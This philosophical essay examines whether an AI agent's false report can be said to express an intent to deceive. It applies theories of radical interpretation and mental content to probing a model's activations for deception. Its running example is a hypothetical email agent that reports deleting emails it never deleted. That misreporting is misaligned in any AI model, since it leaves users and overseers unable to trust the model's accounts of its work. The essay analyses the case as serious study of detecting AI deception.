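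Bas van Fraassen, in a later paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, shows that whether a theory can be made true depends on which constraints on interpretation one accepts. He describes a language whose only non-logical word is "water", and a theory in that language which implies that infinitely many things are water. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false as long as "water" refers to water. Putnam can make it true only by insisting that the accepted constraints don't settle what "water" refers to.

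### What might exclude the rivals

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 that an interpretation must also explain how predicates combine. Suppose speakers accept "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but reject it when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" applied to attached rabbit parts, the white foot would be a white gavagai, and speakers should accept the phrase for the brown rabbit too. The linguist could decide that "white" means "part of a white animal". But the same speakers call the brown rabbit's foot a "white foot", so "white" would need a different meaning there. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", "white" can keep its ordinary meaning in both phrases.

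This makes the rivals less attractive, but it may not rule them out. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) gives detailed interpretations of fragments of English on which "rabbit" applies to rabbit parts or to momentary slices of rabbits. Evans's point also doesn't count against Putnam's shuffle, which treats every predicate alike. The shuffle replaces each white rabbit with something to which both the shuffled "white" and the shuffled "rabbit" apply.

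Donald Davidson added beliefs to the problem. A speaker who says "gavagai" when a hare runs past may use the word for hares as well as rabbits, or may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit. An interpreter would need to know what the speaker believes to know what the word means, and vice versa. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Davidson called this radical interpretation. It is possible because of what he called the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent, so that mistakes and lies show up as exceptions.

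Charity excludes interpretations on which a speaker is wrong about nearly everything, but it doesn't exclude a shuffle of what the speaker's words refer to, because the shuffle leaves every true sentence true. Davidson accepted this, and held that shuffling a satisfactory theory of a speaker's language always produces another satisfactory one. In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman objects that this is far from self-evident. A theory of someone's language is part of a larger theory of their behaviour, so a shuffled version would have to fit the behaviour as well as the sentences.

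The most detailed set of constraints comes from Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis gives the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of every particle in his body, and what would happen if things were different. The problem is to get from these facts to what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and wants another, not how anyone could find this out in practice.

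Of Lewis's six constraints, three are especially relevant to deception:

- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want what we would in his place. This version allows for bad evidence and unusual training, so an interpreter should attribute to Karl the mistakes that such a history would lead us to make.
- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
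- **Manifestation.** What Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.

Manifestation creates a circle because the interpreter must already know whether the speaker has a reason to deceive before deciding whether to take a report at face value. One method Lewis considers is to guess at the speaker's attitudes, interpret the speech, revise the guess and repeat until nothing changes. He prefers to start with all of Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and to assign meanings to his words afterwards. For the email agent, this would mean looking at how it used its queries and what it had learned about the inbox before deciding what its report expressed.

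Rationalization is weaker than it looks. In decision theory, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, which adds up how much it wants each outcome $o$, weighted by how likely it thinks the outcome is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose the email agent reports success because it wants the user to believe that the emails are gone and expects the report to have that effect. Another interpretation swaps this outcome with rain in Paris in both the agent's beliefs and its desires, so that the agent wants rain in Paris and expects its report to bring it about. The report's expected utility is still a sum of the same numbers, only in a different order, so the report is equally rational under both interpretations. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls this kind of underdetermination a "huge problem" for theories that attribute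 whatever beliefs and desires best rationalise an agent's actions.

The principle of charity rules out the rain interpretation, since the agent has no evidence that reports affect the weather. In his 1984 paper, Lewis adds that we should prefer interpretations with natural referents, whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences. For example, the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object of a sort, but a word is unlikely to refer to it. This preference counts against reinterpretations like the cherry one, and against most shuffles.

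Suppose we swap "the user believes that the emails are gone" with "the task is marked complete". If the report can be expected to have both effects, both beliefs are reasonable. Both desires are ordinary, and neither involves a strange object. Charity and naturalness therefore give us no reason to prefer either interpretation, although only one makes the report an attempt to deceive.

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. He concedes Quine's point about the parts of sentences, and he expects that in some cases no interpretation will satisfy every constraint and several compromises will be equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ on what someone believes or wants. A proof that this could happen would only convince him that "we have not yet found all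 the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. Still, it is a reasonable reaction to the case of the completed task. Before concluding that there is no fact about what the agent wanted, one should look for something the interpretation has left out, such as what the agent does when it can complete the task without misleading anyone.

### Radical interpretation for neural networks

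Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to interpret AI systems in this way. He argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a model, since *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know whether a proposition is something the model believes, wants or merely supposes. He therefore sets the goal of thought logging, which is building a system that records an AI's most important attitudes as they change. A log of the email agent might show a judgment that no emails have been deleted, then a goal of making the user think they have been, and then the report.

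Davidson's interpreter observes only behaviour, Lewis's knows all the physical facts, and Chalmers's knows the computational facts: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis said that his problem was not a real-life task, since nobody has such knowledge of Karl, the person being interpreted. Chalmers points out that researchers can come close to having such knowledge of an AI system, and can also find out what the system would do under other conditions.

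The log also requires a theory for inferring attitudes from computational facts. Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory of this kind exists, though he expects partial ones. Many existing theories appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses that state. He says that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies".

The main criticism of the proposal starts from those indeterminacies. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpreting an agent. If so, a thought log has no unique sequence of beliefs and intentions to record, and its contents will depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. One log could list the goal of misleading the user where another lists finishing the task. According to the paper, one can respond either by giving up interpretivism,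 the view that an agent's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, or by justifying constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

The criticism doesn't refute Chalmers, because he isn't committed to interpretivism. He lists it as one of several theories and notes a trend towards theories that combine information with use. But no theory on his list yet lets a researcher derive a unique log from a list of activations, so he still needs to answer the criticism by supplying stricter constraints.

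*Language Without Propositions* (2026) objects that Chalmers borrows radical interpretation but leaves out the principle of charity, and argues that charity cannot apply to language models because they state falsehoods on a massive scale. Lewis's version of charity allows a speaker to be wrong often, as long as the errors make sense given the speaker's evidence and training. A model trained to continue text plausibly could make many such errors. Chalmers also replies that models answer many questions correctly and consistently. Where a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, he suggests that it may have no definite belief, as sometimes happens with people. This is more like Lewis's thief than gavagai, because several interpretations fit the model roughly and none fits it well.

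### Does complete access settle the question?

On one view, looking inside a system settles a good deal about which interpretation is correct. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. It might behave exactly like a person and have none of a person's beliefs. No test of its behaviour would reveal this, but anyone who opened it would find the table. Language models are not such look-up tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

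Internal evidence can also exclude less exotic interpretations. Suppose that the email agent's activations contain the number of deletions, zero, when it writes its report, and that replacing this zero with the true total of eligible emails changes how the agent describes its work. It would then be hard to argue that the agent had lost track of how many emails it had deleted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more general reason for confidence. They admit that there may be no clear test of whether activations really represent something in the world. But they adapt a well-known argument for believing in the unobservable entities of science, which is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true.

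The opposing answer is that internal facts need interpreting too. A researcher who labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it is in much the same position as Quine's linguist. A feature that responds to every mention of a rabbit also responds to every mention of a thing with attached rabbit parts. Likewise, a state that is active whenever the email agent is about to mislead its user may also be active whenever the agent is about to close an unfinished task. The no-miracles argument gives us no reason to prefer one of these labels over the other if they predict the same things.

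Millière and Buckner argue that even when researchers use interventions to show that a model relies on the information an activation carries, they haven't shown that the activation could be correct or incorrect about anything. That requires a standard of correctness, which has to come from a theory of what the activation is supposed to represent. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, think we can attribute intentions without internal evidence. They hold that we can see that a chatbot answers questions, much as we can with people, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Their argument would justify attributing intentions to the email agent, but we still couldn't tell from it which intention led to the false report.

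*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) gives an example that shows why even a complete record of one run may not be enough to interpret it. In a certain model of Texas Instruments calculator, a particular hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is stored in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of that type. Suppose the state has different effects in one defective calculator. Lewis says that the number is still in register 17, but nobody could learn this by examining only the defective calculator. Similarly, an activation pattern in one conversation might count as a record of the number of deletions because of its role in thousands of other conversations.

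This gives researchers a good reason to study many runs, but it leaves open which kind is relevant. The kind might be this exact model or every model trained from the same base, and the pattern might have different roles in each. Lewis counts the choice of kind as a further source of indeterminacy.

Access to every weight and activation therefore rules out some interpretations but doesn't guarantee that only one will remain. Lewis's interpreter had equivalent access to Karl, and Lewis still expected some questions to have no answer. Some differences between the remaining interpretations are as harmless as a choice of coordinates, but indeterminacy about the aim of a report would matter because the charge of deception depends on that aim.

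### What every acceptable interpretation agrees on

Even if several interpretations are equally good, some claims may hold on all of them. Lewis suggests that when the best interpretations conflict, we may attribute to Karl only what they agree on. On this cautious option, an attribution is determinately true if it holds on every acceptable interpretation, determinately false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Lewis also mentions a more daring option, which is to attribute everything that any of the best interpretations assigns. The email agent would then both have and lack the aim of misleading its user.

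Suppose researchers have studied the email agent thoroughly and three interpretations remain. On all three, the agent registered that it had deleted nothing, and it presented its report as true. The interpretations differ on why it did so.

| Interpretation of the false report | "It believed that it had deleted the emails" | "It said something it took to be false" | "It meant to mislead the user" |
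|---|---|---|---|
| A. It wanted the user to think that the emails were gone | No | Yes | Yes |
| B. It wanted to have the task marked complete, whatever the user believed | No | Yes | No |
| C. It wanted to avoid stating a failure, and expected the user to see the truth in the log | No | Yes | No |
| **Verdict** | **Determinately false** | **Determinately true** | **Indeterminate** |

Under interpretation C, the agent is like the frightened witness in the murder trial. The researchers can say that the agent said something it took to be false without choosing between A, B and C. On Carson's definition of lying, they can also say that it lied. They can't say this on the traditional definition, which requires an intent to deceive, because it is indeterminate whether the agent had one.

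One odd consequence of the rule is that "It wanted to mislead the user, or to have the task marked complete, or to avoid stating a failure" is determinately true, even though none of its three parts is determinately true by itself. The whole statement is determinately true because each interpretation makes one part of it true. Asking which of the three it really was assumes that there is a further fact, and under the rule there is no such fact.

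The claim that an agent said something it believed to be false is also more robust, for another reason, than the claim that it intended to mislead. Lewis requires an agent's beliefs to be the same whether we express them in its language or in ours. An interpreter who reassigns the meanings of the agent's words must therefore reassign its beliefs to match, so the mismatch between what it said and what it believed remains. An intent to mislead, however, must be about what the user will believe. If an interpreter takes the intent to be about completing the task instead, it is no longer an intent to mislead.

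Whether each claim is determinately true depends on which interpretations count as acceptable, even though the model itself stays the same. If a fourth interpretation, on which the agent had lost track of the deletions, is also acceptable, then "it said something it took to be false" becomes indeterminate as well. If B and C are not acceptable, then "it meant to mislead the user" becomes determinately true.

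New evidence can rule out an interpretation. For example, the agent might keep making false reports after the task has been marked complete, which counts against B, and stop when it learns that the user can see the log, which counts against C. In that case the question was only underdetermined. The rule applies to interpretations that fit all the facts, including undiscovered ones. A researcher who applies it to interpretations that fit the experiments done so far will learn only what those experiments have established.

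People can also disagree about the standards. An interpreter who accepts Lewis's constraints will reject some interpretations that someone with only Quine's evidence would allow. Lewis took his constraints from common sense about persons, and it isn't obvious that they suit a language model. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* argues that what AI systems represent, and what makes them represent it, could both be alien to us. The agent might then have an aim that we have no word for and that only partly overlaps with misleading a user or finishing a task. An interpreter who considered only human motives could still settle on one interpretation, because they would never have considered the correct one.

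## What could make an internal state be about deception?

A frog shoots out its tongue at passing flies, and also at small black pellets thrown past it. The same state in the frog's brain triggers the tongue both times. Perhaps the state means "fly" and the frog was wrong about the pellet, or perhaps it means "fly or pellet" and the frog was right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If the content of a state includes everything that activates it, the state can never be wrong. A theory of content therefore has to explain why some of the things that activate a state count as mistakes.

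Quine's linguist had a whole language to interpret, but the disjunction problem arises even for a single state, such as a direction in a model's activations. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play a dishonest car dealer, and the model assures a customer that a car with a broken gearbox is in perfect condition. Researchers find a direction that is active during this lie and others like it. Its content could be any of the following:

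- "This is false."
- "My instructions are to deceive."
- "This character is deceiving someone."
- "Raters would disapprove of this." (Raters are the people who score a model's answers during training.)
- "This will mislead the listener."

All five are true of the dealer's lie, so we can't tell from the lie which of them the direction represents. An intent to deceive has to be about what the listener will believe, and only the last of the five is. A direction that represents "raters would disapprove of this" would be little help to a developer who wants to detect that intent, because it would also respond to swearing.

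### Information and dependence

Some theories of content start from the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarises a strict version from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain, given normal background conditions.

Suppose that our direction is active in 50 of a model's 100 replies. Of these 50 replies, 40 are false, and the other 10 are true but misleading answers that the model gave because its prompt told it to deceive. No other reply is false or follows such an instruction. Then

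$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{active}) = \tfrac{40}{50} = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{false or instructed} \mid \text{active}) = \tfrac{50}{50} = 1$$

By Dretske's definition, the direction carries only the information that a reply is false or instructed, which is a disjunction like "fly or pellet".

A more forgiving measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025) uses in *Representation in large language models*:

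$$I(Z; A) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid A)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty, in bits, about a property $Z$ of the reply, and $H(Z \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the direction is active. In the example, the direction carries 0.61 bits about whether a reply is false and 1 bit about whether it is false or instructed. It carries information about both properties, and if we choose the one it carries more information about, we still choose "false or instructed".

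Dretske's own remedy was to tie a state's content to the period in which the state was learned. If an animal meets only flies while it is learning to use a state, the state comes to mean "fly", and if a pellet triggers the state later, the animal has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. This is hard to apply to a language model, because the training text contains many kinds of lies and the training has several stages with different aims.

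Researchers can give an internal state a more specific label than the evidence supports. In a small experiment reported in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to separate coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and unsettled puzzles. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. This does not establish that the model represents impossibility. The model labelled half of the plain contradictions as paradoxes, and Lee suggests that it may register only that a statement resists an ordinary coherent reading.

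Jerry Fodor proposed a different way to pick out the mistakes, called asymmetric dependence. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped having this effect, painted mules would stop too. But zebras would still have this effect on someone who had learned to spot the paint.

Suppose our direction responds to instructions to deceive only because such instructions usually lead to falsehoods. If developers retrained the model so that falsehoods no longer activated the direction, the instructions would no longer activate it either, but if they removed only the response to instructions, the response to falsehoods would remain. By Fodor's rule, the direction would therefore mean "this is false", and its response to instructions would be a mistake. If each response could survive without the other, neither would be a mistake, and the rule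 would give us no reason to choose one meaning over the other.

The rule can also select something less interesting than we hoped. The frog's tongue responds to flies only because it responds to small, dark, moving things, so the rule selects those things rather than flies. By the same reasoning, our direction might represent only the kind of wording that liars tend to use.

### Structure

Other theories explain what a state is about by its relations to other states. In a rat's brain, certain cells are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the pattern of connections resembles a map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes similar findings in language models, whose activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Researchers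 might likewise find that the activations for lying, misleading, joking and honest error are arranged by how similar these acts are.

A resemblance of this kind proves little by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that mappings between two sets of things are trivial to find. In Williams's example, distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches prey. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the resemblance. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world.

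There is some evidence of such sensitivity. In one study that Williams discusses, researchers extracted the change that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the model's activations for other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The change had no effect in 37% of cases, however.

It is harder to show what the success depends on. A model could rely on the relation between countries and their capitals, or only on which names often occur together in text. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit one relation better than the other, then comparing the effects on performance. This is possible because the two relations sometimes differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. One could do the same for deception by comparing how acts of deception actually differ from one another with how people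 write about them. But the five candidates concern different properties of the same reply, and a resemblance between two patterns may fit more than one candidate.

### What training selected for

Another way to define a mistake is to compare what a state does with what it is supposed to do. In animals, evolution can supply the standard. The state that triggers the tongue exists today because it helped the animal's ancestors to eat. Philosophers who accept this general idea still disagree about what the state represents:

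- **Karen Neander** looks at what the state has the function of responding to. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Neander holds that a toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects. The toad is then right about the pellet, although it gets nothing to eat.
- **Ruth Millikan** looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. The tongue and the stomach need food, so the state represents food and the pellet is a mistake.
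- **Nicholas Shea** looks at what explains why the behaviour lasted. Frogs kept snapping at little black things because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. The pellet is again a mistake.

Fodor objected that selection can't settle what a state represents. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that if all flies are small, dark, flying things, and nothing else is, then a mechanism for catching flies is also a mechanism for catching small, dark, flying things. Shea can reply that the two properties always occur together but don't explain the same things, since a fly's dark color isn't what feeds the frog. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the frog's state represents "fly" or "food".

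Shea's theory is the easiest to apply to language models because it covers behaviour that lasts because of learning from feedback, which is how language models come to behave as they do. On this theory, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly because it has been stabilised by processes such as natural selection or learning from feedback. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system produces that outcome.

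We then have to know what the task is. In pretraining, the first and largest stage for the models in this literature, a model predicts the next token in a huge collection of existing text, and each error slightly changes its weights. A direction that is active when a character is lying would help with this task. A car dealer who is lying about a gearbox will probably change the subject when the customer mentions a mechanic, and a model that detects the lie can predict this better. The content that explains the success is "this character is deceiving someone". The model's own honesty is irrelevant, because other people wrote the text.

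Pretraining doesn't reward truth for its own sake either. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard yet. A pretrained model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong, but it succeeds at its task because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

In a common method of later training, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model to get high scores from that network. Williams argues that this selects answers for what they mean, including whether they are true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that a model's internal states can acquire truth as their standard of correctness. On this view, our direction could come to mean "this is false".

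But training changes the model's weights according to the raters' scores, and raters can only mark down the falsehoods they notice. Suppose they let popular myths pass and penalise rudeness. A direction that helped the model avoid low scores would then respond to rudeness but not to the myths. "Raters would disapprove of this" would describe its content better than "this is false", even though falsehood may have caused many of the low scores.

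Other kinds of training would support the remaining candidates. If developers reward a model for following instructions, including instructions to play a liar, a state that means "my instructions are to deceive" would be useful. If raters reward convincing reports whether or not they are true, a model could raise its scores by representing what a listener will wrongly believe, and a direction could come to mean "this will mislead the listener".

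The state's content therefore depends on which stage of training counts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that fine-tuning, the later stage, is too marginal to give a model a function that involves the world. Its main evidence is that GPT-3, before any fine-tuning, outperformed earlier models that had been fine-tuned. This shows where the model's ability came from, but under a function theory, content depends on why a particular state persists, and a short stage of training can change that. Developers have also put far more effort into fine-tuning since GPT-3.

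Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two complications: it is unclear whether a model's learning from examples in its prompt should count as a stabilising process, and selection also happens among whole models, because people soon stop using the less successful ones.

On any theory of this kind, a direction's content can change even if what activates it stays the same. The direction might mean "this character is deceiving someone" after pretraining and "raters would disapprove of this" after months of feedback. A researcher could not tell which it meant from the finished model's activations alone, and would need to know how developers had trained the model.

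### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that we need to find the one correct content of a state. In her view, a computational theory explains a system by describing the mathematical function it computes. Saying that a state is about flies adds a gloss, which connects the computation to the ability we want to explain. Someone who studies how toads feed may say that the state means "food", and someone who studies how toads see may say that it means "small, dark, moving thing", without either being mistaken about the toad.

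This makes the disjunction problem much less troubling for our direction. The underlying theory would refer only to activations, weights and the functions they compute. A company that filters fiction could gloss the direction as "this character is deceiving someone", and a company that checks facts could gloss it as "this is false". The drawback is that a gloss reflects the interests of whoever supplies it, so if "deception" is only a gloss, the label can't by itself be evidence that the model intended to deceive.

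### Do language models represent anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein treat the theories as a set of conditions and argue that language models meet each of them. Models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect their behaviour. These states support some ordinary patterns of reasoning, and their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. The states also result from selection, since training keeps weights that reduce error. Unlike genetic mutations, the changes in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because evolution and training both define a goal and distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

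Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes identified from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To test whether the probes had just worked out the board from traces of the moves, the researchers edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Yetman adds that the model hadn't simply memorised games, since it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training.

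Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system trained only on text could represent things beyond text, which some philosophers doubt. They point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have heard about it from others. A model's training text links it to the world in a similar way. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they don't think this link is enough, and also require a history of selection that gives a state the function of carrying information about what it represents.

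All this makes a good case that language models represent some things, but it doesn't show which of the five contents our direction has, because Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions could hold for any of them. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that different sets of properties can share a structure, and that what exactly models represent is a further question. Othello is also an unusually easy case because its rules determine how every square affects the legal moves. The researchers therefore knew what should happen when they changed the model's representation of a square, whereas nobody has such rules for deception. Even for Othello, Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles.

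### Harding's three tests

Harding turns the philosophers' conditions into tests that researchers can run on a language model. Her example is BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose that BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To show that some set of activations represents parts of speech, the researcher needs three results:

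1. **Information.** A probe can predict a word's part of speech from the activations, including for sentences outside the probe's training data.
2. **Use.** If the researcher removes the information about parts of speech and leaves everything else alone, BERT's judgments get worse.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong. If the researcher changes them so that "waltzes" registers as a noun, and BERT then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, they were wrong before.

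The use test rules out information that a probe can find but the model never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond, from which someone with good enough equipment might work out the word.

The difficult part is to leave everything else alone. Let $x$ be the activation before the change and $x'$ the activation after it. Let $g_Z$ be a probe for the property that the researcher wants to remove, and $g_Y$ a probe for any other property. Harding requires that

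$$H(g_Z(x')) > H(g_Z(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(x) \,\|\, g_Y(x')\big) \approx 0$$

The first condition is that the probe for $Z$ makes less certain predictions, and the second is that the other probes' predictions hardly change. Both must hold for every probe that reads the activations in a way that the rest of the network plausibly could.

To apply the tests to our direction, we need situations in which one of the five candidates is true and another is not. Each cell of the table describes such a situation for one pair of candidates.

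| | "My instructions are to deceive" | "This character is deceiving someone" | "Raters would disapprove of this" | "This will mislead the listener" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"This is false"** | Tell the model to deceive someone with true statements only | Have it summarise a story in which someone misleads with the truth | Have it repeat a myth that the raters believe | Ask it for an example of a false sentence |
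| **"My instructions are to deceive"** | | Have it summarise a spy novel accurately | Tell it to bluff in a game in which raters reward bluffing | Tell it to lie to a user who already knows the truth |
| **"This character is deceiving someone"** | | | Have it write a story about a swindler that raters will like | Have it read a liar's lines to a user who has the script |
| **"Raters would disapprove of this"** | | | | Have it give a rude but accurate answer |

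The information test checks whether the direction is active in these situations. If it is active when the model gives an example of a false sentence, that is evidence that it represents "this is false" rather than "this will mislead the listener". In the use test, the researcher would remove the information about falsehood and keep the information about what listeners will believe. If the model then got worse at marking a quiz but could still predict what a misled customer would do next, it had been using the information about falsehood.

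### Where the tests run into trouble

The candidates are usually correlated, so it is hard to remove one and keep the others. A popular method trains a linear probe to detect a property, deletes the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can detect the property. Harding shows that this can also delete information about other properties, while a nonlinear probe may still recover the target property. Subtracting a direction, as Luikham did, carries a similar risk because it removes whatever lies along that direction.

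Harding says that if two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that nobody can change one without the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. Researchers should try the situations in the table before accepting this, because a failure to separate two properties with present methods may only be underdetermination.

New situations bring back the disjunction problem. Suppose our direction has always responded to lies, but also responds to a rude but accurate answer. It might mean "raters would disapprove of this", or it might mean "this is false" and misrepresent the rude answer, as the frog may misrepresent the pellet. We can't tell which from the direction's response alone.

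The misrepresentation test checks whether a correction improves the model's output, so someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Suppose the model repeats a myth that its raters believe, and a researcher changes the activations so that the myth registers as false. The model then gives the right answer, which is an improvement if the task is to tell the truth but not if the task is to please the raters. Harding stipulates a task and a measure of success for each experiment, while Williams wants the training history to determine them. Harding's approach is more practical, but two researchers who use different measures can reach different verdicts about the same activations.

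Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not just how they make one trip. Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation test, because a representation doesn't lead to success or failure by itself. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will consistently get lost, and someone who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right.

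This objection matters a great deal for deception because a liar uses an accurate representation of the facts to mislead other people. Suppose that the email agent correctly represented that it had deleted nothing, but reported success anyway. Its report would be false, but researchers would have no misrepresentation to correct. If the agent had instead miscounted and also wanted to mislead, correcting its count might only have helped it lie more carefully. So if correcting a model's representation of the facts doesn't improve its false report, we can't conclude that the model had no such representation.

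Yetman's alternative does not require success. On this account, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Our direction could then mean "this will mislead the listener" if the model used it in many tasks to take account of what listeners will come to believe. But a model that used the direction to detect when it was about to mislead someone and correct itself would meet these conditions just as well as a model that used it to lie.

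## Can a model intend to deceive without a separate internal state for deception?

The designer of a chess program once said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that program's queen around the board. But the habit was a by-product of how the program chose its moves, and nothing in the program represented the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

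Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who passed on the story, thought the designer had described something real about the program. If so, a system can have something like a belief without a separate internal state for it, and the same could hold for an intention to deceive. A model might then mislead people on purpose even if researchers searched it for a direction that means "this will mislead the listener" and found none.

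### Predicting a system by what it wants

There are three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could trace the currents in its circuits. A programmer could ignore the circuits and work through the code, assuming that the machine runs it correctly. An opponent usually assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, works out its best move, and expects it to play that move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls these the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance.

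The intentional stance is risky, since it fails whenever the computer plays badly, but it saves a huge amount of work. For example, we can all predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, but we couldn't do it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

People already take this stance towards language models. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who decides that Gemini is confused because it "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another, so he corrects it in the prompt and tries again. They follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it isn't necessary.

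This can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. One is that having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside the person that outsiders can only make educated guesses about, and the other is that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wanted a position between the two, and he defended it using a picture made of dots.

### Nine hundred dots

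The picture has six panels, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black squares like a bar code. It also added random noise, which made some dots the wrong colour. One panel has hardly any wrong dots. In another, half the dots are wrong, and nobody could tell that there was ever a bar code.

Suppose we want to send one of these panels to a friend. We could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or we could write "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. At 1% noise there are about nine exceptions. Ten binary digits are enough to number any dot in the panel, since $2^{10} = 1024$, so a plain list of exceptions takes about 90 bits. A cleverer code can do slightly better. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the exceptions cost on average about

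$$900 \left( p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p} \right) \text{ bits}$$

This is a standard formula from information theory, and it gives the following costs:

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for a full listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

We also need a few bits to describe the bar code itself. At 25% noise, mentioning the bar code still saves enough bits to be well worth doing, but at 50% it makes the description slightly longer than the full listing.

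Dennett's test is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. Calling a panel of 900 black or white dots "F" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a code with a name for every possible panel would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, "it meant to mislead the user" is a short phrase, but it shortens the description of a model's behavior only if talk of beliefs and aims also helps to predict many other cases.

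Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. This one rule determines everything that happens. But people who watch the grid soon start to talk about "gliders", which are five-cell patterns that move diagonally across it, and "eaters", which destroy gliders. The cells themselves never move, but we can predict where a glider will be in a hundred ticks without computing the state of any cell, provided that nothing gets in its way.

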